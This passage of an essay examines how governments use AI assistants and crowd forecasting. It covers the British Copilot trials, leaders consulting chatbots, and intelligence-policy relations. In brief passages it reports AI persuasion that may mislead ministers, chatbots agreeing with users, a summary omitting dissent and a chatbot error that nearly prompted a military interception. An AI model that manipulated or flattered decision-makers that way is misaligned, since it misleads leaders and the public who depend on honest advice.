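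A minister reading a long, impressive AI briefing may therefore be unable to tell whether it is informing or misleading her. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the companies building these models could tilt the outcome by deciding which positions the models will argue for. This is close to Goldhaber's worry about tilted advice.

The researchers tested only one restraint, which was to make the AI's replies shorter and slower. People who talked to the restricted AI rated its arguments as weaker and felt that they had learned less, each by about 12 points out of 100. An office could target errors more directly by having staff check the claims in a briefing before the minister reads it. That would take time, and it would work only if the staff did not use the same model to check them.

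It is hard to know how well these results apply to leaders. The trials with the clearest designs, which covered forecasting assistants, number puzzles, persuasion and the Habermas Machine, involved more than 14,000 people, but none set out to recruit senior decision-makers. The executives who forecast Nvidia's share price come closest, but they were making a one-month forecast about someone else's company.

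Knowing more about an issue may protect leaders a little. In the persuasion experiments, AI's advantage over human persuaders was 5.4 points among people who knew more about the issue and 7.0 among those who knew less. Time helps more, since the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 when the researchers asked people about their views again five to ten months later. But a leader may have only a few hours between reading a briefing and approving a model's release, and she can't easily reverse the decision once the effect wears off.

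## AI tools already used in government and boardrooms

Civil servants in several countries now use AI at work, and governments have surveyed thousands of them about it. Most of them use it for ordinary office work.

The most detailed breakdown comes from Britain's Department for Business and Trade. In late 2024 it gave 1,000 staff licences for Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant that works inside programs such as Word and Outlook. For *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025), the Department for Business and Trade analysed diaries from 300 of these people, who had recorded what they used Copilot for over a week. Their 1,424 entries fall into these broad groups:

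| Kind of use | Entries | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting, editing and summarising | 975 | 68% |
| Searching and simple questions | 181 | 13% |
| Data analysis and brainstorming | 130 | 9% |
| Forecasting | no category | – |
| Everything else | 138 | 10% |

The most common single use was transcribing or summarising a meeting. Some people may have used Copilot to forecast, since someone who asked it how likely a trade deal was could have recorded that as brainstorming or "other". But the department chose its categories after research with users, which suggests that forecasting rarely came up.

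Other evaluations describe similar habits but don't give comparable counts. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Evaluation findings* report that one in three participants in an Australian government trial used Copilot daily, and that people mainly used it to summarise and rewrite. Nearly all the evidence on everyday use in government is therefore about handling text, and very little covers the forecasting and analysis that supporters of reasoning tools care about most.

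### Minutes saved

In the largest British trial, 20,000 government employees had access to Copilot for three months in late 2024. The Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) reports that users saved an average of 26 minutes a day, or about 13 working days a year, and that 82 percent would not want to go back to working without it.

Users estimated the 26-minute saving themselves by choosing from ranges between less than five minutes and more than an hour, and the average uses the midpoint of each range. Only 7,115 of the 20,000 users answered the survey. If the rest saved nothing, the average would be about 9 minutes. That assumption is probably too pessimistic, but people who found Copilot useless had less reason to answer.

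A later study also surveyed people without Copilot. In *An Evaluation of DWP’s Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026), the Department for Work and Pensions compared 1,716 users with 2,535 non-users, adjusting for differences such as job and enthusiasm for AI. It estimated that Copilot saved users 19 minutes a day. However, the department had given licences to volunteers and people nominated by colleagues. People who volunteer for new software may already work faster than those who don't, and the department had no measurements from before the trial to check this.

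The Department for Business and Trade was more sceptical in its own evaluation. It counted time as lost if someone threw away Copilot's output or did a task only because Copilot was available. This cut the average saving on a data analysis task from 2 hours to 0.6, and turned a 1.5-hour saving on generating images into a half-hour loss.

The department also watched 11 people work, some with Copilot and some without. Copilot users summarised reports in about 13 minutes, compared with 42 for the others, and their summaries were more accurate. But they took about four and a half minutes longer to analyse data in Excel, and scored 1.5 out of 5 for accuracy, while the others scored 2.7. With so few people, these differences could easily come from the participants' skills rather than from Copilot. Still, users had reported in their diaries that Copilot saved them time on data analysis, so some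 may not notice when it slows them down.

The department found no robust evidence that the time savings had made it more productive, though it had collected little data on productivity. Colleagues of Copilot users hadn't noticed any improvement. Some users said they had spent the saved time on strategic work, and others said they had taken a lunchtime walk.

None of the three British evaluations measured whether officials gave ministers better advice or whether ministers made different decisions. The Department for Work and Pensions reported that work quality improved by about half a point on a seven-point scale, but staff were rating their own work.

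A summary can save time and still mislead. Suppose an official uses Copilot to summarize a long report for a minister on whether to make AI companies test their models. If Copilot leaves out a strong dissent in the report, the official saves half an hour, but the minister never learns that the experts disagreed. All three evaluations would count this as a success if the official was pleased with the summary. Policy teams in the 20,000-person trial complained that Copilot struggled with nuance and with sources that contained conflicting opinions.

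A department could test for this fairly cheaply. It could ask officials to write advice on the same question with and without AI, then have experienced colleagues compare the recommendations without knowing which ones were written with AI.

### Tools made for officials

The British government has also built its own tools. A central team called the Incubator for AI built Redbox, which helped civil servants summarise policy and prepare briefings. The Department for Business and Trade got a version running within a month in 2024, then adapted it so heavily that the department now calls it DBT Assist.

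DBT Assist offers staff a choice of tools for specific jobs instead of a blank chat window. One extracts information about companies from internal databases. Another, the Submissions Checker, reviews the papers officials send to ministers. *From Redbox to DBT Assist* (Dennen and Chernbumroong, 2026) quotes a policy adviser who valued the checker's independent critique of a submission's argument and evidence.

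The Submissions Checker comes closest of these tools to what supporters of reasoning tools have in mind. But the evidence for it is one favourable comment from an adviser, which the department published about its own product. The adviser's main example of a benefit was that fewer papers came back for corrections. Nobody has shown that ministers decide differently after reading papers checked with it.

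The Department for Business and Trade makes a bolder claim for another system, which analyses global supply chains. It says its team won a government award for "informing major policy decisions". To judge that claim, an outsider would need to know which decisions these were and what ministers would have done without the analysis.

The central team retired Redbox's code in December 2025. By May 2026 the government had also closed Parlex, which searched decades of parliamentary debates, and two assistants for charity advisers and pharmacists. It kept Consult, which analyses responses to public consultations, and Extract, which digitises old planning documents. According to Global Government Forum's *UK closes AI pilots amid ‘strategic changes’ to prioritise legacy tech overhaul* (2026), the minister responsible, Ian Murray, said the pilots had succeeded but that newer, widely available products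 had overtaken several of them. He wanted the staff to work on replacing outdated computer systems instead.

The closures therefore support Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt's worry that the market may soon provide equally good tools. They don't show that officials disliked the tools they had. Redbox mostly summarised and drafted text, which every large AI company's products do. A tool that checks ministerial papers or searches a department's own trade precedents might last longer, because fewer companies have the data or a reason to build it.

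### What leaders have asked chatbots

Some politicians consult chatbots themselves. Swedish Prime Minister Ulf Kristersson told the newspaper *Dagens Industri* in August 2025 that he used them "quite often", at least for a second opinion. *AI in government?* (Danh, 2025) quotes his examples, which included asking what others had done and whether the government should think the complete opposite. Asking for the opposite view is a sensible precaution with a chatbot that tends to agree with its user. Kristersson didn't claim that using chatbots had changed any particular policy.

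*New Scientist* used freedom of information law to obtain records of what Peter Kyle asked ChatGPT while he was Britain's technology secretary. According to The Independent's *Tech secretary asks ChatGPT for policy advice*, Kyle asked why small businesses were slow to adopt AI, what terms such as "quantum" meant, and which podcasts would help him reach a wide audience. Carrigan notes in *How do government ministers use ChatGPT?* that the answer about small businesses was a list of ten problems. A junior official could have given him a similar list, though perhaps more slowly. The records can't show whether he used the answer.

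In November 2026, a train passenger photographed an aide to British Prime Minister Andy Burnham using ChatGPT on a draft speech to Welsh Labour. Politis' *Με prosecco και ChatGPT επεξεργαζόταν την ομιλία του Βρετανού πρωθυπουργού*, a Cypriot account of the British reports, says that the aide wanted a passage about the loss of industry to be more emotional. The case is unusual because the government has said whether the advice was used. According to EconoTimes' *Downing Street Says Aide Sought ChatGPT Feedback on Speech Draft* (2026), it said that the suggestions did not go into the speech. But the government had an obvious reason to say so, since an opponent was already mocking the prime minister as "AI Andy".

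In December 2025, US President Donald Trump reportedly spent hours talking to Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's AI company, during a meeting with Musk in the Oval Office. House Judiciary Committee Democrats (2026), citing press reports in a letter to Trump, wrote that he asked it to forecast how Venezuelans would respond if the United States captured their president, Nicolás Maduro. Grok replied that Maduro was deeply unpopular and that many Venezuelans would probably celebrate. A few weeks later, Trump ordered the military to capture Maduro. Exiled Venezuelans in the United States celebrated, and Trump reportedly thought afterwards that Grok was "ingenious".

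*Does White House ask AI to decide policy?* (The Korea Times, 2026) points out that there is no evidence that Grok determined the operation. Trump may already have decided. Grok's answer could have changed his decision only if he would have called off the operation after being told that Venezuelans would be angry. Musk was also in the room, so even if the conversation swayed Trump, it would be hard to separate Grok's influence from its owner's.

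The forecast's apparent success proves little either. People who had fled Maduro's government were the most likely to celebrate, and their reaction is weaker evidence of how people still in Venezuela felt. Trump also didn't ask about much of what a president would need to know, such as how many people would die and who would govern afterwards. A leader who sees the chatbot answer one easy question correctly could trust it too much on harder ones.

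The same letter describes a case in which AI seems to have come closer to changing events. Earlier in 2026, the US military received an intelligence report that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. Forces were preparing to intercept the ship when officials discovered that the report's author had relied on a chatbot, which had misidentified the cargo. The letter is partisan and relies on press reports for this story too. If the story is accurate, the chatbot's error could influence commanders who trusted the analyst's report, even if they didn't trust AI or know that anyone had used it.

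These cases became public through an interview, a records request, a photograph and press reports, so they are a poor guide to how often leaders use AI or what they usually ask. The public can't use freedom of information laws to find out what an AI company's chief executive asks a chatbot before approving a release, because those laws don't give access to a private company's chats. The executives who consulted ChatGPT about Nvidia's share price did so in an experiment, which doesn't show how they use AI in the boardroom.

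Better government records could let historians compare the chatbot answers officials received with what those officials did next. FedScoop's *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo* reports that the US National Archives tells agencies to keep AI inputs and results as records if they rely on them for decisions.

### The adoption gap

Forethought worries that the US government is using too little AI, at least of the right kind. In *The AI Adoption Gap*, Vaintrob (2025) argues that the government is falling further behind the private sector. Private job advertisements were four times as likely as public ones to involve AI, and public-sector professionals reported using it less than most Americans did. The Defense Department accounted for 70 to 90 percent of federal AI contracts, so the civilian agencies that might regulate AI were especially far behind.

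Vaintrob expects the gap to widen, partly because organisations that use AI well gain money and experience that help them use it better. A constant delay can also become a bigger disadvantage as progress speeds up. If the length of task that AI tools can handle doubles every year and an agency is always a year behind, then when companies have tools for two-hour tasks, the agency's can handle only one-hour tasks. Two years later, the figures are eight hours and four, so the gap has grown from one hour to four even though the delay is still one year.

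She thinks a government in this position might be unable to understand or respond to dangers from AI. Companies and other groups with better tools could gain power at the expense of democratic institutions. In a crisis, agencies might then rush to automate without enough testing, when the available systems were most capable and most dangerous. Adopting AI gradually now would give agencies time to hire experts and learn from small mistakes.

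She also warns that hasty adoption could let whoever controls the systems subvert government decisions, or lead other countries to speed up their own programmes. She recommends looking for measures that make adoption faster and safer, such as hiring technical staff and fixing old data systems. In case that fails, she suggests preparing emergency teams of AI experts who could join the government at short notice.

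In a comment on *The AI Adoption Gap*, a reader asked for more discussion of the downsides, including government dependence on AI. Vaintrob acknowledges that relying on AI could weaken oversight of the companies that supply it. An agency that depends on one company's model for its daily work would have reason to hesitate before restricting that company.

The evidence for the gap is also somewhat indirect, because job advertisements measure hiring, and a government can use a lot of AI without hiring anyone to build it. Federal adoption has since accelerated, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), though a handful of large agencies still account for most of it. Companies have been adopting AI too, so it's unclear whether the gap has closed.

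Even if Vaintrob is right about the gap, closing it would mainly increase the use of AI tools. She accepts that poor judgement by key decision-makers, polarisation and selfish choices also affect how well a government responds. An agency with excellent AI tools could still answer to a leader who ignores its findings.

### What slows governments down

Many of the obstacles Vaintrob describes are older than AI. They include complicated purchasing rules, outdated computer systems, a shortage of technical staff and slow security clearances for new hires. Officials also have little to gain from trying something new and a lot to lose if it goes wrong. In a Google Cloud survey of US federal agencies, 75 percent of respondents cited budgets as a constraint, 41 percent old systems and 37 percent a lack of skills. Google sells discounted AI to these agencies, so it has an interest in presenting price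 as the main problem.

Agencies can also start using AI tools before those tools receive formal approval. FedScoop reports that the Agriculture Department is sponsoring Grok's application for a high-level federal security authorisation, while the Treasury and other agencies already use it to some extent. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Office of Rep. Dave Min, 2026) reports that one member at a congressional roundtable in April 2026 expressed alarm that federal workers might be putting sensitive data into chatbots.

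Some British government staff had an approved AI tool but weren't sure what information they could put into it. One user at the Department for Business and Trade (DBT) admitted to being more hesitant than necessary because the information might be sensitive. Some people there also used Copilot less when their managers were wary of it. To build trust, DBT Assist labels AI-generated text and cites page numbers, so that officials can check claims before putting their names to them.

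Irish government departments let civil servants use certain AI tools but forbid them to use AI to generate answers to questions from members of parliament or journalists, according to *Government departments deny using AI to answer questions from TDs* (Hosford, 2026).

Security settings can also determine what a tool can do. Most organisations in the 20,000-person trial kept Copilot off the internet and limited it to their own documents. That precaution is reasonable for summarising a confidential paper, but it would make Forethought's automated forecaster much less useful, because the forecaster depends on recent news.

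## What governments did with crowd forecasting after the ACE tournament

Long before officials had chatbots, some governments tried to improve their decisions with crowd forecasting, which combines many people's probability estimates into one forecast. The United States has the longest record. Its intelligence agencies funded much of the research showing how accurate crowds can be, but then made very little use of the forecasts.

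The first attempt was a prediction market on political events that DARPA, the US military's advanced research agency, was preparing in 2003. According to the Los Angeles Times' *America’s top spies go up against a crowd*, anyone with a credit card could have bet on assassinations, coups and terrorist attacks. Members of Congress worried that terrorists could profit from their own attacks, and forced DARPA to drop the plan before anyone could test the market's forecasts.

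The ACE tournament, which cost about $50 million over four years, avoided this objection because forecasters couldn't profit from their predictions. Many people in the intelligence agencies were sceptical anyway. "Crowds produce riots. Experts produce wisdom," Mark Lowenthal, a former senior CIA analyst, told the newspaper in 2012.

### A market without an owner

By then the agencies also had their own prediction market, the classified one whose accuracy Stastny and Lehner later compared with that of analysts' reports. *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022) gives the fullest account of what happened to it. IARPA launched the market in 2010 with an office under the Director of National Intelligence. Over its lifetime, it received about 190,000 forecasts from 4,300 people.

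IARPA develops new methods and then looks for another office to run them. The National Intelligence Council, which coordinates assessments across the agencies, took over the market for a while and then returned it to IARPA. IARPA's leaders decided that running a finished system was not their job, and the funding ran out in 2020.

One person who knew the market well estimated that analysts had cited it in only 10 to 20 finished reports, or one report for every 9,500 to 19,000 forecasts. If that is right, a policymaker who read the agencies' reports would almost never have come across a crowd forecast. The market might still have influenced reports that didn't cite it. For example, an analyst who saw a low price might have toned down an alarming sentence without saying why.

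The forecasts from ACE had even less success. They came from prediction polls, in which people state probabilities directly and an algorithm combines them. Agencies circulated the Good Judgment Project's training course among their analysts, but none of the people Samotin and colleagues interviewed knew of any attempt to put the polls' forecasts into finished reports. An agency that already trains its analysts can add a short course without changing how it writes reports. But Tetlock and colleagues credited the algorithm, which the agencies hardly used, with a larger gain in accuracy than the training.

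Research continued in the meantime. IARPA ran a competition from 2016 to 2020 to combine human and machine forecasts, and another programme on what would have happened if events had gone differently. *A Roadmap to Implementing Probabilistic Forecasting Methods* (Ciocca, Horowitz and Rosen, 2022) lists 14 US government forecasting programmes since 1994. Only three had no closing date as of 2022. One was a CIA project that uses statistics to study political instability. The second was the classified market, which had already lost its funding, and the third has since closed.

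Most of the others were research projects that were always going to end, so the failure was the lack of a permanent successor, not their closure. Ciocca and colleagues, writing for Perry World House, a policy centre at the University of Pennsylvania, blame this partly on researchers who had no particular user in mind. They add that better forecasts are harder to show off than a stealth aircraft, and that government buyers often want a more mature product than research agencies will pay to develop.

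### From Foretell to RAND

In September 2021, a deputy director of national intelligence announced that the National Intelligence Council would try crowd forecasting again. The new programme, INFER, grew out of Foretell, a public forecasting site at Georgetown University. A University of Maryland laboratory and the company Cultivate Labs opened INFER's public site in February 2022, and its first questions covered AI, quantum computing, biotechnology and climate change. The organisers expected to open two more platforms that year, for people in civilian agencies, the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies.

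The platforms for officials seem never to have opened. RAND, a research organisation that does a lot of work for the US government, took over INFER in February 2024 and renamed it the RAND Forecasting Initiative. At the time, RAND described classified sites as something INFER had hoped to add in the future (RAND, 2024).

In a review of its first year, RAND (2024) counted 32,565 forecasts on 124 questions. In the project closest to AI policy, researchers asked the crowd how soon China could make advanced chipmaking equipment and compared the answers with those of RAND's own analysts. They wanted to use the results in proposals for keeping the United States ahead in AI. RAND also collected forecasts about security crises for an unnamed part of the US government. The review mentions several plans to inform policymakers but no decision that the forecasts changed. However, RAND published it only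 three months after the relaunch, which was probably too early for the forecasts to have changed any.

In May 2025, RAND (2025) still aimed to make the initiative "the world's leading crowdsourced forecasting enterprise on policy questions", but it has since shut the platform down. The programme collected 200,901 forecasts from 3,433 people. RAND keeps the accuracy rankings and scored questions in an archive, but gives no date or reason for the closure there. The initiative seems to have lasted until at least the autumn of 2025. RAND's *Forecasting Best Practices* is an interview with the winners of a tournament that ran from May to September, probably in 2025, because RAND launched the initiative under that name only in September 2024.

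The platform may have closed because it had too few government customers, because a funder changed its priorities, or because cheap AI forecasts made a human crowd look like a poor investment. We don't know the reason, so we can't count the closure as evidence for any particular obstacle. RAND has continued to work on the method. *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft* (Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro, 2026) presents forecasting as a supplement to analysts' existing techniques.

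### Why analysts didn't use the forecasts

Samotin and colleagues tried to find out why the classified market and ACE had so little effect on intelligence reports. Between June 2021 and May 2022, they interviewed 25 people who had produced or read intelligence, each for half an hour. The interviewees' jobs ranged from regional analyst to ambassador and national security advisor, and half had spent at least 12 years in government.

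The researchers first took five possible explanations from earlier work on technology, risk and bureaucracy. They then asked each person how to get new forecasting programmes past the research stage and make them permanent, and sorted the answers by explanation. An answer could count towards several explanations, and the average was 1.8.

| Explanation | What it means | Interviewees |
|---|---|---|
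| Bureaucratic politics | Analysts gain nothing by using the forecasts, and no office has the job of promoting them | 15 (60%) |
| Lack of interest | Decision-makers don't find numerical probabilities useful | 14 (56%) |
| Perceived efficacy | People don't know how accurate the forecasts are | 12 (48%) |
| Ease of use | The platform takes too much time or effort | 2 (8%) |
| Lack of transparency | People don't trust a method they can't follow | 2 (8%) |

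Some interviewees thought using the market could harm an analyst's career. The market gave junior and senior analysts' forecasts the same standing, which threatened people who had built their reputations on expertise. Numerical forecasts also leave a record of who was wrong. Other interviewees hadn't seen the point of the market. One former analyst had assumed the people using it were bored and had no real job to do.

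The complaint about usefulness is more serious. One interviewee said that most major foreign policy choices don't depend on whether an event's probability is 20 or 40 percent. That is sometimes true. The AI company leader in the earlier example should pause at any risk above about 17 percent, so she would pause at either 20 or 40 percent, but not at 10. Forecasters can't know which differences matter unless someone tells them what the decision-maker is choosing between, and the people running the market often had no way to find out.

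The percentages in the table are less reliable than they look. The researchers asked about remedies and inferred the obstacles from the answers, so someone who said the programme needed a powerful sponsor counted towards "lack of interest", even if they thought policymakers would find probabilities very useful. The coding was also generous, because an answer counted towards an explanation if any of the three researchers thought it was related, although they discussed their differences until they agreed. The gaps between the top three explanations are small enough to be due to chance.

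The low figures for ease of use and transparency may also be misleading, as Samotin and colleagues acknowledge, because people who hardly used the market had little chance to find it clumsy or opaque. When the researchers asked what information should accompany a crowd forecast, most people wanted an explanation of the method, and several wanted to know who had taken part. One also said that the market's forecasts were hard to cite in the format that finished reports require. Existing routines also seemed to matter a lot in the American cities that tested new letters.

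Samotin and colleagues warn that their interviewees probably don't represent intelligence professionals in general, that starting with five explanations could have led them to miss others, and that the perceptions they measured could be wrong. They found many of the interviewees through earlier forecasting projects. They think it is unclear how this would distort the answers, but people who like crowd forecasting may be quicker to blame bureaucracy than to conclude that the forecasts weren't very useful.

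### The search for a champion

Many of those who cited a lack of interest thought a few senior people could fix it. "You just need a sponsor," one said, preferably someone who controls money. If an undersecretary asked to see the crowd's forecast in every briefing, analysts would have a reason to include it. Another interviewee thought that putting some forecasts in the President's Daily Brief, an intelligence summary, would make other offices want the same for their own work.

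This is plausible but hard to test. Someone can explain almost any failed programme by saying it lacked a champion, and the researchers had no similar programme with a champion for comparison. It is also unclear from this explanation how to find a champion. One interviewee suggested collecting stories of accurate forecasts that had changed an important decision, because a few would persuade analysts better than any study of accuracy. But a programme that nobody senior uses will have trouble producing such stories.

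Champions of crowd forecasting also leave, and institutions can lose interest, as the National Intelligence Council did after briefly running the market. A rule would last longer, and 60 percent of the interviewees wanted to require analysts to mention crowd forecasts and explain any disagreement with them. One interviewee hoped this would make it harder to cherry-pick evidence as a report moved up the hierarchy. Others expected analysts to resent the requirement or treat it as a formality. Even if analysts complied, policymakers could still disregard the forecasts.

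The interviewees were also divided over where to put a new programme. Ten named the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) and eight the National Intelligence Council. Samotin and colleagues lean towards ODNI because the council has already given up the market once. They suggest creating an office within ODNI to introduce new analytic tools across the agencies, which would at least address the complaint that nobody was responsible.

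### Britain's Cosmic Bazaar

Supporters of a new American programme often pointed to Britain. In April 2020, the British government launched Cosmic Bazaar, a forecasting tournament for civil servants, diplomats, police officers and intelligence staff. Participants could use only public information, and the site ranked them by accuracy. According to The Economist's *How spooks are turning to superforecasting in the Cosmic Bazaar* (2021), 1,300 people from 41 departments and several allied countries made more than 10,000 forecasts in the first year. About 200 of them took part regularly, and 30 to 40 questions were open at a time.

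By November 2021 the total had reached 19,000 forecasts, and Ciocca and colleagues called the results "amazing", referring to how many people used the platform. They give no accuracy figures and no example of a minister who acted on a forecast. The American market had attracted more than three times as many people, yet analysts hardly ever cited it. Many civil servants may enjoy forecasting, or learn from it, without affecting the advice ministers receive.

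Cosmic Bazaar has probably closed. A former British Treasury adviser who now runs forecasting workshops for government departments says the UK has closed its internal forecasting market. This presumably means Cosmic Bazaar, although it was a prediction poll rather than a market. The adviser gives no date or reason for the closure.

### Czech ministries and Ukrainian refugees

The non-profit Czech Priorities went to Czech ministries and asked what they needed to know, rather than building a platform and hoping that officials would consult it. By early 2023, working with Metaculus, it had made forecasts for 12 public institutions, two non-governmental organisations and one foreign ministry. The topics included the demand for teachers, personal insolvency and how many children would start school late.

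Each project began with several meetings to find useful questions. About 100 forecasters then discussed these questions for three weeks. Afterwards the group sent the ministry a written report and met officials to plan how to use it. Sometimes the group also drafted e-mails for officials to forward to their colleagues.

Its best example came from earlier work. When Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, widely circulated estimates suggested that tens of thousands of refugees would reach the Czech Republic by the end of the year. The group's forecasters expected far more. Czech Priorities turned their forecast into two scenarios, of 300,000 and 500,000 people, and worked with a research organisation to use them in a study on how to help refugees settle. More than 430,000 refugees came. According to Czech Priorities, several ministries used the study when designing housing, education and employment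 programmes.

This is better evidence of use than anything from the American programmes, but it is the organisers' own account. They don't say what the ministries had been planning before the study. Officials would also have seen large numbers of refugees arriving, and would probably have expanded their plans without the forecast. If the forecast had influence, it may have made the ministries' programmes larger or started them a few weeks earlier, which could still have mattered a great deal to families who needed housing.

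The ministries may have used the forecast because they had an urgent problem, were already designing programmes to deal with it, and received the forecast as part of a study of what to do about housing and schools. Officials didn't have to work out what a probability meant for their budget. In other projects, officials chose topics that seemed generally useful or supported an argument the ministry was making. Czech Priorities found that these officials usually had too little reason to act on the forecasts.

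The group also struggled to keep its forecasters, and the number taking part each week fell from about 160 to about 40 over six months. The questions that ministries could use were often narrow and needed a lot of research, so few people wanted to answer them. The group therefore planned to find good forecasters through tournaments with attractive, short-term questions, and to give the ministries' questions to a smaller team of proven forecasters.

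It concluded that it was essential to have officials who were curious, interested in the future and comfortable with probabilities. Where there were none, it thought forecasts might have to reach policymakers through journalists or campaigners. Its proactive approach also carried the risk that officials who spent hours helping to write questions and then couldn't use the answers would not want to hear about forecasting again.

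### Whether to try again

The former Treasury adviser thinks forecasters have been working on the wrong problem. They spend weeks perfecting a question's wording, while senior officials often don't know which risks to ask about. Funders have put tens of millions of dollars into platforms and research reports that hardly any decision-makers read. The team that trains some 50,000 British policy officials wanted workshops, but the adviser could not find funding for them.

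Even a relevant forecast may not reach the minister. Her private office or a senior official clears her papers, and according to the adviser, they would probably send back a paper with a bare percentage for being too technical. Some ministers the adviser worked with couldn't read a graph properly.

For the adviser, the main benefit of numbers comes earlier, when officials discover that they disagree. Suppose two officials both write that an AI company is "likely" to report a dangerous incident voluntarily. When asked for numbers, one says 55 percent and the other says 95. In explaining the difference, they may find that only one of them knows the company hid a previous incident. The advice to the minister could improve even if it contains no numbers. Small gains in accuracy matter much less on this view, though the forecasts can't be wildly wrong.

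The adviser runs workshops, so has an interest in moving money to them from platforms, and draws on experience rather than a controlled comparison. But the point about wording is well founded. When Ciocca and colleagues asked officials what probability "moderately likely" implied, most answers ranged from 50 to 75 percent. The problem remains under official US standards, which allow analysts to use "likely" for anything from 55 to 80 percent.

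Ciocca and colleagues make a more optimistic case, based partly on interviews in which most officials said they preferred percentages to words. This is compatible with the finding that decision-makers lack interest in probabilities, because an official may prefer "70 percent" to "likely" when she reads a forecast and still never ask for one. The two studies are not independent evidence, since they share an author and appear to use the same 25 interviews, with nearly identical quotations.

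They recommend a central office to run the programme, prediction polls instead of markets because polls are easier to explain, an explanation of the reasoning behind each forecast, and a way for policymakers to submit questions. On average, their interviewees gave a 74 percent chance that the US government would adopt a crowd forecasting platform within five to ten years. The end of that period is still some years away, but adoption wasn't defined in the question, so a platform that a few hundred analysts used for fun might count.

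*Collaborative Intelligence*, a Federation of American Scientists memo for the administration that took office in 2025, accepts much of the criticism but still recommends another attempt. It blames earlier failures largely on internal politics, and says the tournaments favoured questions that were easy to write and score over ones policymakers cared about. It proposes that officials from bodies such as the National Security Council help write the questions, and that the forecasts go into briefings those officials already receive. It suggests two organisations that could run the programme, one of them RAND, through the initiative that has since closed.

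Under this plan, officials would also review how forecasts had influenced decisions, which none of the American programmes seems to have done systematically. Before seeing a forecast, they could write down what they intended to do, then compare that with what they did afterwards. This would be far more informative than counting forecasters, though it wouldn't prove what caused a change.

The memo opens with a much bolder claim from Jason Matheny, RAND's chief executive. He said that making forecasts about strategies one percentage point more accurate would be worth tens of billions of dollars, given the cost of the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. But the extra point has no value if the president would invade at either 60 or 61 percent.

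### What an AI forecaster would change

AI would solve the problem of keeping a crowd of forecasters together. A model can research a narrow question about school admissions as easily as one about a war, and it would still be available after three months. A ministry could get an answer the same afternoon instead of waiting three weeks, and ask again whenever its plans changed.

AI forecasting could also help officials decide what to ask. According to the former Treasury adviser, people who build AI forecasting tools keep finding that users want help working out which questions matter more than they want a probability. A tool could read a draft policy, list 50 ways it might fail, and estimate the chance of each. Most of the list might be useless, but that matters less when the forecasts cost little to produce. To pick out the few risks that could change the minister's mind, the tool would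 still need to know which options she is seriously considering, and she may not want to put that in writing.

AI can also explain its forecasts, whereas the classified market's forecasts did not systematically come with explanations. Explanations may help people trust a forecast, but they aren't enough to keep a programme going. RAND's platform closed even though its forecasters wrote 183,752 explanations, almost one for every forecast.

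An AI tool would partly avoid the problem of ownership. The classified market needed an office to run it and thousands of people to trade on it, whereas an official can consult an AI forecaster alone. More people might therefore use forecasts, but they would do so privately. Their colleagues couldn't see or challenge the forecasts, and nobody would record whether they had been right. An agency would still have to make someone responsible for AI forecasts to include them in the briefings that everyone reads.

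AI forecasters could improve analysts' incentives or make them worse. Using one doesn't elevate junior analysts over senior ones, but it does give managers a number to compare with an analyst's judgement. An analyst who feared being second-guessed by a crowd may fear being second-guessed by a machine more, especially if she thinks it could replace her. Samotin and colleagues expect AI tools to meet many of the same obstacles as the prediction market did.

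The private office would also remain, though a tool could make its work easier by turning probabilities into a few scenarios with a plan for each, as Czech Priorities did with the refugee forecast. But scenarios leave out some of the information, so a minister who sees plans for 300,000 and 500,000 refugees doesn't know which is more likely, or how likely it is that a million will come.

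## Intelligence estimates and the leaders who receive them

Crowd forecasts hardly ever reached American policymakers, but intelligence agencies have been sending them expert assessments for more than 75 years. The most authoritative kind is the National Intelligence Estimate, which gives the combined judgement of all the US intelligence agencies. Unlike the prediction market, these estimates have an office responsible for producing them and a regular route to senior officials. Scholars disagree about how often the estimates change what leaders do.

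### Close to the policymaker or far away

Much of the argument is about the relationship between the analysts who write intelligence assessments and the policymakers who receive them. Sherman Kent, a historian who later ran the CIA's Office of National Estimates, argued in 1949 that analysts need guidance from policymakers but must keep enough distance to stay objective. *Intelligence-Policy Relations and the Problem of Politicization* (Rovner, 2008) describes distance as the orthodox view in the agencies' early years. Robert Gates, who directed the CIA in the early 1990s, worried more about analysts being too far from policymakers. An analyst who doesn't know what a minister has to decide this week can write an objective report that doesn't help the minister decide.

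Stephen Marrin turned this dilemma into a testable hypothesis. It holds that analysts close to policymakers write useful but distorted assessments, while distant analysts write undistorted ones that do little to improve decisions. Marrin has also argued that strategic analysis has little influence on American foreign policy in any case, because policymakers do their own analysis and trust it more.

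Richard Betts argued that in the best-known intelligence failures, decision-makers made the crucial mistakes more often than the people who collected or analysed the information. Even analysts who spot a danger have to convince leaders who trust their own judgement and resist bad news. Critics such as Eliot Cohen and Ariel Levite think better collection and better methods would produce more accurate warnings. On this view, leaders who ignore late or irrelevant reports are using their time sensibly. A more accurate and timely reasoning tool should therefore gain influence if the critics are right, but if Betts is right, leaders will resist it as they resisted the analysts.

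*The Politics and Psychology of Intelligence and Intelligence Reform* (Jervis, 2006) argues that policymakers say they want the best intelligence but don't, because it often raises doubts and challenges their policies. *The Limits of Intelligence*, a Wilson Quarterly summary of a later Jervis article, adds that presidents of every party have this problem because they are trying to lead confidently in an ambiguous world. The agencies also sometimes have little to offer. Henry Kissinger asked, "Why the hell should we know better than the government that's being overthrown?" when members of Congress complained that nobody had foreseen the 1974 coup in Portugal.

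People who think intelligence does matter usually point to particular cases, such as the American warnings before Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. They also have some indirect evidence, since leaders sometimes go to a lot of trouble to change an estimate, which would make little sense if estimates had no effect.

### Why leaders put pressure on analysts

Politicization means bending an assessment, or its presentation, to suit a policy or a leader. Rovner found it puzzling that a president would risk a scandal by trying to change an estimate when no law obliges him to pay attention to it.

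Rovner argues that leaders want estimates they can use in public. Voters and legislators can't see secret information, so they find the agencies' support unusually persuasive. He expects leaders to pressure the agencies when two conditions hold. First, the leader has publicly committed to a policy, which makes it embarrassing to retreat. Second, the policy faces opposition from what he calls a critical constituency, a domestic group that can damage the policy or the leader's career. A leader without serious opponents has little need for the agencies' help.

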